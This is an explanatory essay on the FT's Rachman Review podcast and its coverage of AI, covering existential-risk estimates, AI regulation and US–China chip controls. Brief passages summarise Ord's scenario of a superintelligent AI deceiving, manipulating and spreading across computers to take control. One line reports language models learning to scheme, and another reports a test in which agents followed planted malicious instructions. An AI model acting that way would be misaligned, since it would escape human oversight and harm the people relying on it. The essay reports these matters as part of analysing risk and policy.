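# The Rachman Review and its episodes on artificial intelligence

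## What the podcast is, who makes it and who listens

*The Rachman Review* is the weekly foreign affairs podcast of the Financial Times (FT), the London business newspaper. Gideon Rachman, the paper's chief foreign affairs commentator, presents it. Most weeks he talks to one guest for a little under half an hour about one problem in world politics, such as a war, an election or the rivalry between the US and China. Artificial intelligence comes up only a few times a year, so most people who hear about it here came for other subjects. The AI episodes are worth following as a group because they show when the subject became pressing enough for a foreign affairs programme to cover, and who came on to explain it.

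### Rachman and his books

Rachman joined the FT in 2006 after fifteen years at The Economist, where he was a correspondent in Washington, Bangkok and Brussels. In his book *Zero-Sum World* (2010), he argued that the financial crisis had ended a period in which all the big powers could expect to gain from globalisation. *Easternisation* (2016) is about the shift of wealth and power from the West towards Asia, and the strain this puts on American dominance. *The Age of the Strongman* (2022) is about Vladimir Putin, Xi Jinping, Donald Trump and other leaders who build a cult around themselves and treat courts and the press as obstacles. In December 2022 he discussed that theme with the historian Margaret MacMillan and the former Conservative minister Lord Patten on a panel in the Oxford Martin School's *Public Lectures and Seminars* series.

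His newest book, *War Is Interested in You: The Breakdown of International Order and the Threat of World War Three*, came out on 22 October 2026. The title comes from a saying usually credited to Leon Trotsky. According to the publisher, Rachman argues that a weakening West has given Russia, China, Iran and North Korea an opening to overturn the existing order, and that Trump's presidency has made everything harder to predict. Rachman discussed the book on his own podcast on publication day, with the FT's foreign editor, Alec Russell, presenting. The published description of that episode covers China's designs on Taiwan and the wars in Europe and the Middle East, but not AI.

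So the books and the podcast are both concerned with states. One of the earliest episodes, in November 2019, was on the cult of personality around Xi. For a presenter with these interests, the obvious question about AI is which country gains power from it. He doesn't always start there, but it is the natural starting point for this programme, though not for a technology show.

### How the programme works

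The FT announced the podcast on 20 August 2019 in a 39-second trailer, which is still listed in the catalogue *Explore every episode of The Rachman Review*. It planned to publish episodes on Wednesdays from 9 October, only for subscribers. On 11 March 2020, and again in the next two weeks, the FT said in its episode descriptions that the show was now free on Spotify and would soon be free on Apple Podcasts and other apps. By late April the usual publication day had moved to Thursday, and it has mostly stayed there since.

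Nearly all episodes last between 15 and 35 minutes, and they have become longer. The 49 interviews that the Financial Times released between October 2021 and mid-September 2022 averaged about 24 minutes, while the eleven it released between 17 September and 26 November 2026 averaged 29. The longest of those eleven, at almost 35 minutes, was the conversation about Rachman's own book. An interview with Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, recorded at Davos in January 2026, lasted only 15 minutes.

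Fiona Symon produced most of the episodes up to June 2026. By October Mischa Frankl-Duval had taken over as the regular producer, with Manuela Saragosa as executive producer on many of the autumn episodes. When Rachman is away, an FT colleague does the interview, as happened in seven of the 49 episodes just mentioned. Ben Hall, the Europe editor, covered two weeks of the Ukraine war in March 2022. Roula Khalaf, the paper's editor, and the correspondent Helen Warrell interviewed the head of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Since 28 October 2021 the episode descriptions have regularly pointed to a full transcript on FT.com.

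Four sorts of guest account for most of the list:

- Analysts from think-tanks are the backbone. Emile Hokayem of the International Institute for Strategic Studies has been on at least three times, to talk about Saudi Arabia and about the war with Iran.
- Academics tend to be well-known senior figures, such as the historian Paul Kennedy, the strategist Lawrence Freedman and the political scientist Joseph Nye.
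- FT correspondents report from their own patch. Najmeh Bozorgmehr, in Tehran, described the mood there in June 2026.
- Politicians, serving and retired, appear less often but give the show much of its standing. In January 2026 Rachman had the president of Finland, Alexander Stubb, and then Carney on consecutive days. The Greek prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, followed in May.

Business figures occasionally appear as guests. Bill Gates has appeared twice, in March 2023 and January 2026, and the investor Ray Dalio once, in 2022.

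The podcast's agenda follows the news closely. Russia or its war on Ukraine was the main topic of 23 of the 49 episodes from October 2021 to September 2022. Between mid-January and early June 2026 the Financial Times released 22 episodes, and nine of them were mainly about Iran. This focus leaves less room for artificial intelligence, which changes a good deal every month but rarely produces a single dramatic event.

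### The audience

There is little public evidence of the audience's size, and most of it is chart positions. My Podcast Data, a site that tracks podcast feeds, lists the Financial Times show's positions in the Apple Podcasts charts from 31 May to 3 June 2026. In Britain it ranked between 43rd and 50th in the politics category, and on two of the four days it also ranked in the much larger news category, at 86th and 97th. In France it ranked 47th in politics on 1 June, 74th on 2 June and 63rd on 3 June. In Germany it charted once, at 92nd.

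The podcast's chart position moved 27 places overnight, which is a reason for caution with these numbers. A chart position ranks a show against others in one category, in one country, on one app. It does not show how many people listened, and a show in 43rd place could have a large audience in a busy week or a modest one in a quiet week. It also leaves out everyone who listens on Spotify or the FT's own site. Still, the positions suggest that the podcast has a steady following in Britain and some reach abroad. Around mid-June 2026, Rephonic, a podcast database, recorded the Financial Times show at 35th in the politics charts of both Britain and Italy, 84th in Australia, 164th in Canada and 228th in the US. The US position is low for a programme that spends so much time on American foreign policy.

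The podcast's ratings are good, though ratings are a limited measure. Rephonic gives an average of 4.7 out of 5 from about 1,300 ratings. A listing of the Financial Times podcast on Apple's site had an average of 4.5 from 100 ratings, probably fewer because Apple shows each country's ratings separately. The written complaints are mostly about guests. One American reviewer found the show reflexively left-wing, and one British reviewer decided to unsubscribe because Boris Johnson had been a guest.

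### How often AI comes up

The FT publishes a short description with each episode, giving the subject, the guests and some further reading. These descriptions are the easiest way to count how often the programme covers AI, and they show that it seldom does.

Four episodes have AI as their main subject. Rachman spoke to the law professor Anu Bradford in 2023 for *How much should we fear artificial intelligence?*, and to two journalists in November 2025 about the contest between the US and China. He spoke to the writer Sebastian Mallaby in May 2026 for *The backlash against AI*, and to the philosopher Toby Ord in October 2026 about whether AI could end humanity. Three more episodes could be included on a looser count. *Putting existential risk on the agenda* (2020), Ord's first appearance, paired "thinking machines" with man-made pathogens. The Gates interview of January 2026 covered AI among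 several other subjects. A September 2026 conversation with the political thinker Francis Fukuyama has AI in its title but not in its description.

The feed held about 355 items at the start of June 2026, including a handful of trailers for other FT podcasts. At one new item a week, it would have reached about 380 by the end of November. Four episodes would be roughly 1 per cent of that total, and seven would be just under 2 per cent.

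Both figures are minimums. The count is complete for October 2021 to early April 2023, mid-January to early June 2026, and the autumn of 2026. It is incomplete before October 2021, and more so between April 2023 and January 2026, when the chip dispute between the US and China was most newsworthy. That later period probably had more AI episodes than the two counted here, the Bradford interview and the one on the US and China.

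The complete stretches are more informative than the overall share. The FT released 77 consecutive episodes from 7 October 2021 to 6 April 2023, and none of their descriptions mentions AI. Guests in those months did discuss other technology topics, including armed drones, cyber threats from China and the harm done by social media companies. The last four months of the run came after the release of ChatGPT, when the FT's business pages were covering AI heavily. In 2026, AI is in the title or description of four of the 33 episodes in the two complete stretches, or about one in eight. A couple of episodes either way would change that ratio a lot, but the rise from none in 77 to four in 33 is hard to attribute to chance.

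Counting descriptions that mention AI also misses episodes on neighbouring subjects. *What China makes of 'new cold war' with US*, with Steve Tsang of SOAS, the London university, covered America's "tech war" on China, which overlaps heavily with AI, but its description doesn't use the term. The count also misses what guests bring up unprompted. According to Rephonic's summary of his interview, Lloyd Austin, the former US defence secretary, recommends cheap autonomous weapons and AI-enabled systems as an answer to mass-produced drones. The FT's own description gives no hint of this. Descriptions are written to promote episodes, so they are a poor substitute for transcripts in establishing what someone argued.

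The guests on the seven AI episodes are a philosopher, a law professor, three writers and journalists, a political theorist and the co-founder of Microsoft. None of them builds AI models for a living. That is typical of the programme, which usually invites people who study power, and it means that technical terms tend to get little explanation.

Some terms therefore need defining. Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers need to train and run AI models. It matters to diplomats because chips are physical goods that a government can stop at the border. Export controls are the rules that forbid such sales or require a licence for them. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can be downloaded by anyone, who can then run or adapt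 it. This makes the model hard for a government to restrict after its release. The term "AI race" describes American and Chinese AI development as a contest that one side can win, a description that some specialists dispute.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects. Such a loss could happen even if people survived, for instance if civilisation collapsed irreversibly.

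## 2020 to 2023: AI as an existential risk and a problem for regulators

The first AI episode, *Putting existential risk on the agenda*, came out on 3 September 2020, about six months into the Covid pandemic. The guest was Toby Ord, an Australian philosopher at Oxford. According to the Financial Times description, he told Rachman that the biggest threats to human existence are man-made pathogens and thinking machines, ahead of nuclear war and climate change.

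Ord's book *The Precipice*, published in March 2020, gives the same ranking. He explained his reasons at length that month on the 80,000 Hours podcast, in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020).

### Ord's estimates

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the loss of humanity's long-term potential, whether or not people survive. He dates it to the point of no return, which may come well before anyone dies. If an asteroid were approaching, the catastrophe would occur on the last day a deflection mission could have worked.

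In her review of the book, *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, Kritika Maheshwari points out that the definition includes all of humanity's possible futures, even centuries of war and mass suffering that would be no tragedy to lose. She proposes counting only the good futures.

Ord's best guesses for the next hundred years are these:

| Cause | Chance of existential catastrophe |
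|---|---|
| Exploding star | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcano | 1 in 10,000 |
| Natural pandemic | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with ours) | 1 in 10 |
| All causes, including others not listed | 1 in 6 |

Ord's estimate of the total risk assumes that people will recognise the dangers and act on them. If they mostly carry on as now, he guesses the risk is one in three.

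Humanity's long survival shows that the natural risk of extinction is far below 1 per cent a century. *Homo sapiens* has been around for about 2,000 centuries. If the risk had been 1 per cent in each of them, the chance of getting this far would be 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or roughly one in 500 million. There is no such record for dangers that people have only just learned to create. An engineered pathogen is also worse than a natural one, because evolution favours germs that spread, while a weapons designer may be trying to kill as many people as possible.

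Ord multiplied two guesses to get the table's one-in-ten figure for AI. He gives a 50 per cent chance that someone builds a system more intelligent than humanity this century, which he says matches the typical view of AI experts. If that happens, he gives a 20 per cent chance that people lose control of their future.

Ord's argument for the second guess starts from the idea that humans, and not orangutans, run the planet because of our intelligence and our ability to work together. A cleverer system would take that advantage away. It wouldn't need robots, because it could spread across unsecured computers and pay, threaten or trick people into acting for it, much as dictators have built up power by manipulating others. Ord doesn't claim that such a system would kill everyone, but people kept alive for its purposes would still have lost their future, which by his definition is an existential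 catastrophe.

Ord argues that some developers will still build something so dangerous, because the evidence will always be disputed. He expects some to put the risk at 50 per cent and others at 2 per cent, and those who think it is small to go ahead.

### Can anyone put a number on this?

The main objection is that these numbers are based on very little evidence. Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, noticed that the less precedent a danger in the table has, the higher Ord rates it. Ord agreed that there was a strong connection but didn't think it was a mistake, because precedent is what shows that a risk is low, and without it the worst outcomes are harder to rule out.

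Koehler then asked why Ord didn't start from a low estimate and wait for strong evidence to raise it. Ord replied that demanding proof helps science avoid false positives but is a poor way to decide what to expect. If something more intelligent than humans arrives, he sees no reason to start out nearly certain that humans will stay in charge. Koehler pointed out that this approach, taken too far, would make whatever we know least about the most frightening thing. Ord accepted that something has to limit the worry. For AI, he relies on the comparison with human intelligence and on the argument that a system single-mindedly pursuing a goal has reason to deceive people and take control from them.

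Maheshwari was less sure, and cited the philosopher Tim Crane, who doubted that AI would ever produce genuine thinking machines. Progress since 2020 has made the first half of Ord's calculation much easier to believe, but the 20 per cent figure is still a judgment.

Ord's other defence is that precision hardly matters. He told Wiblin and colleagues that someone who put the AI risk at 2 per cent should act in much the same way as someone who put it at 10. That may be right about policy, but the book's larger claim, that humanity is passing through a short and unusually dangerous period, depends on the size of the total risk. If that risk is one in six per century, the chance of surviving another ten centuries is about 16 per cent, compared with about 90 per cent if it is one in a hundred. Ord accepts that at 1 per cent the dangerous period could last a very long time.

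Ord returned to his estimates in a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, but gave no new figures because he thought none had moved far. In his view, climate risk had fallen, nuclear risk had risen, and the picture for AI was mixed. The game-playing systems that had worried him in 2020 were agents, built to win against an opponent. Language models were not inherently agents, and had absorbed a great deal about human values from what people have written. But the largest technology companies were now racing one another. By November 2025 he found the new systems less reassuring, according to the summary of a podcast interview, *Toby Ord* (2025), because further training had led language models to pursue goals and even to scheme. He came back to Rachman's programme in October 2026.

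### From extinction to regulation

The second episode, *How much should we fear artificial intelligence?*, came out on 6 July 2023, seven months after the release of ChatGPT. In May, leading AI scientists and company executives had expressed a worry like Ord's, signing a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The Financial Times began its description of the episode with scientists' alarm about "potentially catastrophic dangers" and listed an article on executives' warnings as further reading.

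But the guest was Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, and the description says that she and Rachman talked about how the US, Europe and China were approaching the technology. Comparing governments is much more familiar ground for a foreign affairs programme than the subject in 2020, a danger to humanity as a whole. The two subjects are distinct, because a country can win the contest to write the rules and still suffer the catastrophe Ord described.

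The older theme continued in *The nuclear and biological weapons threat*, an episode probably from the same summer, judging by its further reading. Rachman asked Jason Matheny, president of the Rand Corporation think-tank, whether politicians were doing enough about nuclear war, pandemics and "AI without guardrails". Matheny had worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, and here too the question was what governments should do.

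### Bradford's three models

Bradford's book *Digital Empires* came out in the autumn of 2023. In an extract published the following spring, Bradford (2024) describes three ways of governing the digital economy. The American model is market-driven. It protects free speech and innovation, and government is meant to step in mainly for national security. The Chinese model is state-driven, and the state uses technology for growth and to keep the Communist Party in control. The European model is rights-driven, so governments regulate companies to protect individuals and democracy.

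Shortly before the episode, she had applied the scheme to AI in *The Race to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (Foreign Affairs, 2023). She expected Washington to rely largely on voluntary standards, because Congress was gridlocked and many policymakers feared losing the US lead over China. She expected Beijing to spend heavily on AI for surveillance while tightly controlling chatbots, which can produce text that censors would not allow. China's draft rules of April 2023 made developers responsible for such text. The EU was furthest ahead with a general law. Its draft AI Act banned some uses outright, such as predictive policing, and put strict conditions on systems that could discriminate against people seeking jobs or benefits.

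Bradford thought Europe's rules would spread beyond Europe. She said other governments, including those of Australia, Brazil, Canada and South Korea, were already copying European digital laws. Companies would also spread the rules, because it is often cheaper to run one product worldwide to the strictest standard than to build several versions. She calls this the Brussels Effect. An AI developer that wanted to train on European data would have to follow the Act or build a separate model without that data.

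In *Digital Empires*, an October 2023 interview with Hendrix (2023) for the website Tech Policy Press, she acknowledged that the EU was much better at passing rules than at enforcing them, and that large technology companies treated fines as a cost of doing business.

### What the three governments did next

The EU passed its AI law, published it in July 2024, and later postponed a large part of it. In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The main duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The date for high-risk AI built into regulated products is August 2028, according to Song (2026) of the Korean news site Wikitree.

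Other parts of the AI Act went ahead on 2 August 2026. Companies must now tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) notes that the EU's AI Office gained powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models the same day. The omnibus also tightened restrictions on non-consensual sexual deepfakes, as ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* explains.

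This fits poorly with Bradford's scheme. She expected each power to fall back on its founding principle when it faced a hard choice, but here the EU delayed protections for individuals in the name of competitiveness, though it didn't abandon them. The legal scholar Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates, complained in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes were mostly cosmetic and that the EU had only gained time.

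Postponing the AI Act may not help European AI companies much either, if Bradford is right about why they lag. She told Hendrix that the causes were a fragmented market, scarce venture capital, harsh bankruptcy laws and a failure to attract foreign talent, none of which the delay changes.

The Act's influence abroad has been uneven. South Korea passed a broad AI law in December 2024, but Canada's bill lapsed the next month when parliament was prorogued.

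Bradford had seen signs that the US might move towards Europe's approach to regulating AI, and for a while it did. President Biden issued an executive order on AI safety in October 2023, and an essay in Foreign Affairs (2024) found "a surprising degree of convergence" between American, European and Chinese rules. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. That July his administration published a plan for American dominance in AI that called for less regulation, and in December he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

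Her description of the American model held up better than her hopes for change. She had forecast that rivalry with China could lead Washington either to work with Europe or to leave its own companies alone. Under Trump, the second consideration prevailed. She had also told Hendrix that a second Trump term would make policy less predictable and co-operation with Europe harder. She saw no major difference between the parties on technology, but one emerged over AI safety rules.

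The market-driven label also obscures a good deal of American regulation. *The Geopolitics of Digital Regulation* (Huq, 2025), a critique of the three-empires idea, begins with two American laws from the spring of 2024. Congress moved against TikTok because of its Chinese ownership, and a month later Colorado passed one of the first comprehensive state laws on AI. Bradford's exception for national security covers the TikTok law and the export controls on AI chips. The Colorado law is harder to fit under the label, and Trump's December order singled it out for criticism.

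China has stayed closest to Bradford's description. A week after the episode came out, its internet regulator published final rules for chatbots and other generative AI offered to the public. The rules require output to uphold "core socialist values", but the regulator softened parts of the April draft and exempted systems that the public can't use. Since September 2025 companies have also had to label AI-generated content. Bradford's suggestion that censorship was holding back Chinese generative AI looks weaker now, because Chinese companies have since released some of the best open-weight models.

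China's cabinet, the State Council, also put a draft AI law on its legislative plan for 2023. If that produces a single general law, it will resemble the AI Act in form, but nothing in Bradford's account suggests that it would protect people from the state.

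## Mid-2023 to 2025: the US–China contest over AI and chips

When Bradford came on the programme in July 2023 to discuss how governments regulate AI at home, the US had already spent nine months trying to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China. *The Rachman Review* did not release its most direct episode on that effort until November 2025, after Washington had tightened its export controls several times and then started to loosen them.

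### How the chip controls work

Developers train a large AI model on thousands of chips working together for weeks. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of those chips, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. TSMC prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The US can therefore put pressure on China by restricting access to the finished chips or to the machines. It also claims authority over foreign goods that depend on American technology, including nearly all advanced chips.

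The first Trump administration started with chipmaking machines, persuading the Dutch government in 2019 to stop ASML from shipping its best equipment to China. Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, later told The Wire China that Trump's team had pioneered this kind of "choke point" restriction and that Biden's had extended it to semiconductors. In September 2022 Sullivan said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough, and that the US should keep as large a lead as possible.

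The Commerce Department issued its rules on 7 October 2022. They covered chip-making equipment and any chip that reached two limits. The first was a computing-power score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip performs per second by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 4,992. The second limit was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips, which matters when thousands of chips are training one model.

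Sellers needed a licence only for chips that reached both the computing power and connection speed limits, so Nvidia could comply by slowing the connection without reducing computing power. It did this with the A800 and then the much stronger H800.

| Nvidia chip | Computing score | Link speed (GB per second) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | about 5,000 | 600 | Restricted from 2022 |
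| A800 | about 5,000 | 400 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Restricted from 2022 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H20 | about 2,400 | 900 | Allowed until April 2025, and again from that summer |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | Restricted until Trump's decision of December 2025 |

In October 2023 the department closed the gap. It dropped the link-speed test, so a score of 4,800 was now enough by itself to restrict a chip. It also extended the rules to many weaker chips, in most cases those scoring at least 2,400. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scores 2,368.

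The H20 is poor for training models but good for running trained ones, because running a model depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory, and the H20 does this faster than the H100. The H20 became more valuable as developers turned to "reasoning" models, which work through long chains of text before answering and so need a lot of computing power every time someone uses them.

The second Trump administration changed course repeatedly. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, which amounted to a ban. In July it promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from those sales. By then Chinese regulators were questioning Nvidia about possible back doors in the H20 and discouraging companies from buying it.

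In December 2025 Trump went much further and said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government took 25 per cent. The H200 has nearly seven times the H20's computing score. The Commerce Department wrote the policy into a rule in January 2026. Officials review each application, a US laboratory must test the chips, and China can receive at most half the volume that American customers do. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits. Chinese customs officers initially blocked the H200, but Reuters reported later that month that Beijing had approved a first batch for several big technology companies.

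By early 2026, both governments were limiting Chinese purchases of the same chip. China did so to keep its companies ordering from domestic suppliers.

### DeepSeek and the case against the controls

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a little-known company in Hangzhou, released a reasoning model called R1 that anyone could download. Yuan and Harrison (2025), who write for an investment firm's research arm, describe R1 as matching OpenAI's o1 at a supposed 6 to 7 per cent of the cost. A week later DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app on the US iPhone store, and US shares lost about a trillion dollars in a day, with Nvidia accounting for more than half of the loss.

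The cost figure that alarmed investors covered only the final training run of V3, the model underneath R1, and left out salaries, failed experiments and the price of the chips. DeepSeek reported that the run took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. The run was still very efficient. Meta had used about 31 million chip-hours the year before to train its largest Llama 3.1 model.

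DeepSeek's V3 is better evidence that Washington drew its first chip limits badly than of what Chinese companies can do without American chips. DeepSeek trained the model on Nvidia's H800, which those rules allowed Nvidia to sell to China for most of a year. Many people took DeepSeek as proof that the controls had failed, or had even helped by forcing Chinese engineers to be frugal. That view has some merit, because DeepSeek's engineers wrote their own low-level code to get around the slow links between H800s. But the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips and never money.

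A commentary from King's College London goes further, arguing that DeepSeek depended on American technology throughout. It cites the stockpiled Nvidia chips and DeepSeek's admission in September 2025 that its model had "unintentionally" learned from the output of American models. It also repeats an insider's claim that the company had secret access to 50,000 H100s. Nvidia disputed that claim, but the commentary's argument does not depend on it.

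The better case against the controls is that, in the long run, denying China chips could accidentally speed up Chinese innovation. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China Chip War, With Chris McGuire* is built around this worry. Beijing already wanted a domestic chip industry and had been subsidising one since 2014, but China's big internet companies preferred Nvidia's chips and had little reason to put up with Huawei's while Nvidia's were available. The controls gave Huawei customers, who bring in money and help find faults. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2025 that his company's share of China's advanced chip market had fallen from 95 per cent to nothing.

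### The case that they work

Chinese companies can design good chips but have trouble making enough of them. Without ASML's best machines, the manufacturer SMIC has to print fine circuits in several passes on older machines, which is slow and produces more defective chips. McGuire, a former technology official in the Biden White House, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's AI chips for that year would have about 5 per cent of the total computing power of Nvidia's. He expected the figure to fall to 2 per cent by 2027, even if Huawei raised its output sharply, because Nvidia was improving faster.

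The FT's reporting from 2025 supports this. In August the paper reported that DeepSeek had delayed a new model after failing to train it on Huawei chips, and had gone back to using Nvidia's. In November it reported that Chinese local governments were cutting power bills by up to half for data centres that used domestic chips, because those chips used more electricity for the same work.

In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, said that Chinese labs were short of compute both because of the export controls and because they had less capital. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025, and the four largest American cloud companies planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026. Most of this spending gap would remain even if every control were lifted.

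Some chips also get past the controls. The FT found that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached China in the three months after the April 2025 ban on the H20. That is a lot for one lab, but little compared with the American budgets.

On this evidence, the controls have slowed China, mainly by limiting how many experiments its labs can run and how many users they can serve. Whether that was worth the boost to Huawei depends on how long China takes to build its own advanced chip-making machines, which is much harder to forecast. The usual argument for selling China second-best chips is that it would keep Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia. That argument looks weak after 2025, because it works only if Beijing allows the dependence.

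### What listeners heard about it

For three years, *The Rachman Review* rarely made any of this a main subject. No episode description from October 2022, starting the week the rules came out, to early April 2023 names the rules, and neither does any description in the Financial Times feed from August 2023 to December 2024. The podcast often covered China in that period, with episodes on its slowing economy, its military ambitions, Xi Jinping's ideology and the thaw with Biden. In May 2024 Rachman discussed with Michael Froman, the former US trade representative, whether the US had declared economic war on China, but the episode was prompted by tariffs on electric cars and other green goods.

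DeepSeek did not visibly change the podcast's coverage either. None of the nine episodes the Financial Times released between early February and early April 2025 was about it. Most dealt with the shock of Trump's return, a reasonable choice when he was threatening Canada and proposing to take over Gaza.

The most obvious opportunity to discuss the chip controls came on 29 May 2025, when Sullivan, who had done as much as anyone to create them, was the guest for 52 minutes, far longer than usual. The Financial Times's description of the episode mentioned Afghanistan, Ukraine and the Hamas attack on Israel, but not China. The controls may well have come up in that time, but the FT apparently didn't think they would attract listeners.

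Other foreign affairs programmes moved faster. Soon after the October 2022 rules, the Council on Foreign Relations released *The U.S.-China Economic Cold War, With Sebastian Mallaby*, on the likely consequences of the ban. Mallaby was Rachman's guest in November 2024, but to talk about Elon Musk. The historian Chris Miller's book *Chip War* had come out a few days before the rules, and he was in great demand to explain them, as the blogger Noah Smith notes in an interview with Miller on Noahpinion.

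The FT covered the subject heavily on *Tech Tonic*, its technology podcast, which ran series on chips and on Chinese technology. In May 2024 the Rachman feed carried a trailer for one of them, in which the reporter James Kynge travelled to see how China was trying to overtake the West. *Tech Tonic* also responded to R1 within eight days, in the Financial Times' *Tech in 2025* (2025), an episode subtitled "China's AI 'Sputnik moment'". Dividing coverage this way makes sense for a newspaper with many podcasts. But because the FT treated the contest as a technology story, people who relied on Rachman for foreign affairs heard little about one of the main disputes between the two largest powers.

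### *The battle for AI supremacy*

Rachman discussed the contest in November 2025 with John Thornhill, the FT's innovation editor, and Caiwei Chen, who covers China for MIT Technology Review. In its description of *The battle for AI supremacy*, the FT contrasted American chips and research with China's cheaper, more efficient and open approach, and asked whether that approach would let China overtake the US.

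Huang had just drawn attention to the question. Early that month he told the FT that China was going to win the AI race, but within hours he softened this, saying that China was "nanoseconds" behind and that America had to win. Fortune (2025) discussed the question the following week. Huang was lobbying to sell more chips to China, so he had an interest in the answer, and King's College London suggested that he surely knew better.

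Thornhill and Chen set out their views in a written exchange that the FT and MIT Technology Review published on 3 November. The FT listed it in the episode's further reading. The account below is based on that exchange, not the recording.

Thornhill thought it would be rash to bet against China. He pointed out that it accounted for 22.6 per cent of citations in AI research in 2023, against 13 per cent for the US, and held almost 70 per cent of AI patents. The American share of the world's top AI researchers had fallen from 59 per cent in 2019 to 42 per cent in 2022, while China's had risen from 11 to 28 per cent. He expected China to do best at applying open models, especially in robots and drones, where it could draw on its strength in manufacturing.

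Chen was more careful about what winning would mean. She accepted that the US led in frontier research and called chips China's biggest bottleneck. But she drew on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's argument that the lasting advantage from a general-purpose technology goes to the country that spreads it most widely through its economy. She thought China was well placed to do this because shortages had pushed its companies to pool their compute and release their models openly, local governments were already using the results, and the public was unusually optimistic about AI.

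Thornhill's numbers are the weaker part of the case, because patents and citations measure effort more than ability, and Chinese institutions have long rewarded people for producing both. Chen's argument is stronger, partly because it matches the Chinese government's stated goals. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aimed for AI devices and agents to reach 90 per cent penetration by 2030. *How China Caught Up on AI—and May Now Win the Future* (Campbell, 2026) made much the same case two months after the episode.

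### Did cheap, open models put China ahead?

In late 2026 the most capable AI models available to the public come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. That is close to the usual gap. At the start of 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023.

Some accounts make the race sound much closer. Wilkins, in *China Is Starting to Pull Ahead of US in AI Race*, reports a judgment that China "appears to have nearly erased any US lead". These claims can be compatible, because when several models get nearly everything right on a test, their scores barely differ, even if one of them reached that level half a year earlier. An ordinary business may care mainly about the small difference in scores, but half a year matters a good deal to a government worried about cyber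 attacks.

China has clearly overtaken the US in models that anyone can download. Chan (2026) said in July that Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai overwhelmingly dominated the field. Releasing a model this way suits a company short of chips, because customers run it on their own hardware. It also helps win over foreign buyers who would hesitate to send their data to a server in China.

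American companies are among those buyers. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that his company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for its customer-service agent, and called the model good, fast and cheap. By July 2026, according to Chan, there was a big debate over open models in Washington and Silicon Valley.

One worry is security, though the risk depends on how a model is used. A downloaded model doesn't send data to China by itself, so that fear about Chinese apps mostly doesn't apply to it. But it can still have weaknesses that are hard to see from outside. In September 2025 a US government test found that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were given. That looks more like poor safety training than sabotage, but a company using such an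 agent would be exposed either way.

The question in the episode description therefore combined popularity and capability, which have since diverged. Open models made Chinese AI popular abroad but not the most capable. They also bring in less money than selling access to a closed model, and Chinese labs need money, among other things, to close the gap. Thornhill had ended the written exchange by wondering which side was right about openness. OpenAI had already hedged by releasing open-weight models of its own in August 2025.

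### Is it a race at all?

The FT used the word "race" in the episode's description and in several of the articles it recommended alongside it. A month later it published *Could America win the AI race but lose the war?* (2025), an essay whose standfirst called the idea of an end-of-times battle with China "part delusion, part lobbying tool for Silicon Valley".

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* documents the lobbying. It begins with Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America "must win the AI War" and linking to a five-point plan. Companies that want lighter regulation or government contracts benefit from such talk, which is a reason to examine the claim closely, though it may still be right.

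A more basic objection is that a race needs a finishing line. The people who use the word most seriously mean a race to artificial general intelligence, a system that could match humans at most intellectual work and perhaps then improve itself so fast that no rival could catch up. If such a system is coming, a seven-month lead could decide the outcome. If AI spreads more as electricity did, both countries can benefit for decades and "winning" means little. Chan told the House committee that the US would hold the decisive advantage if the contest depended entirely on compute and a race to general intelligence. China's emphasis on adoption suggests that it is betting on AI spreading as electricity did, or making the best of having too few chips to race for general intelligence.

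Specialists were still arguing in 2026 about whether to call the contest a race. Chan took part in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI ‘race’?* (2026) in June, and five weeks later opened his own explainer by describing a "race between the U.S. and China". The label is hard to give up because both governments act as if they are in a race. The US chip controls make sense only if a lead in AI matters, and they gave China a strong reason to believe that it does.

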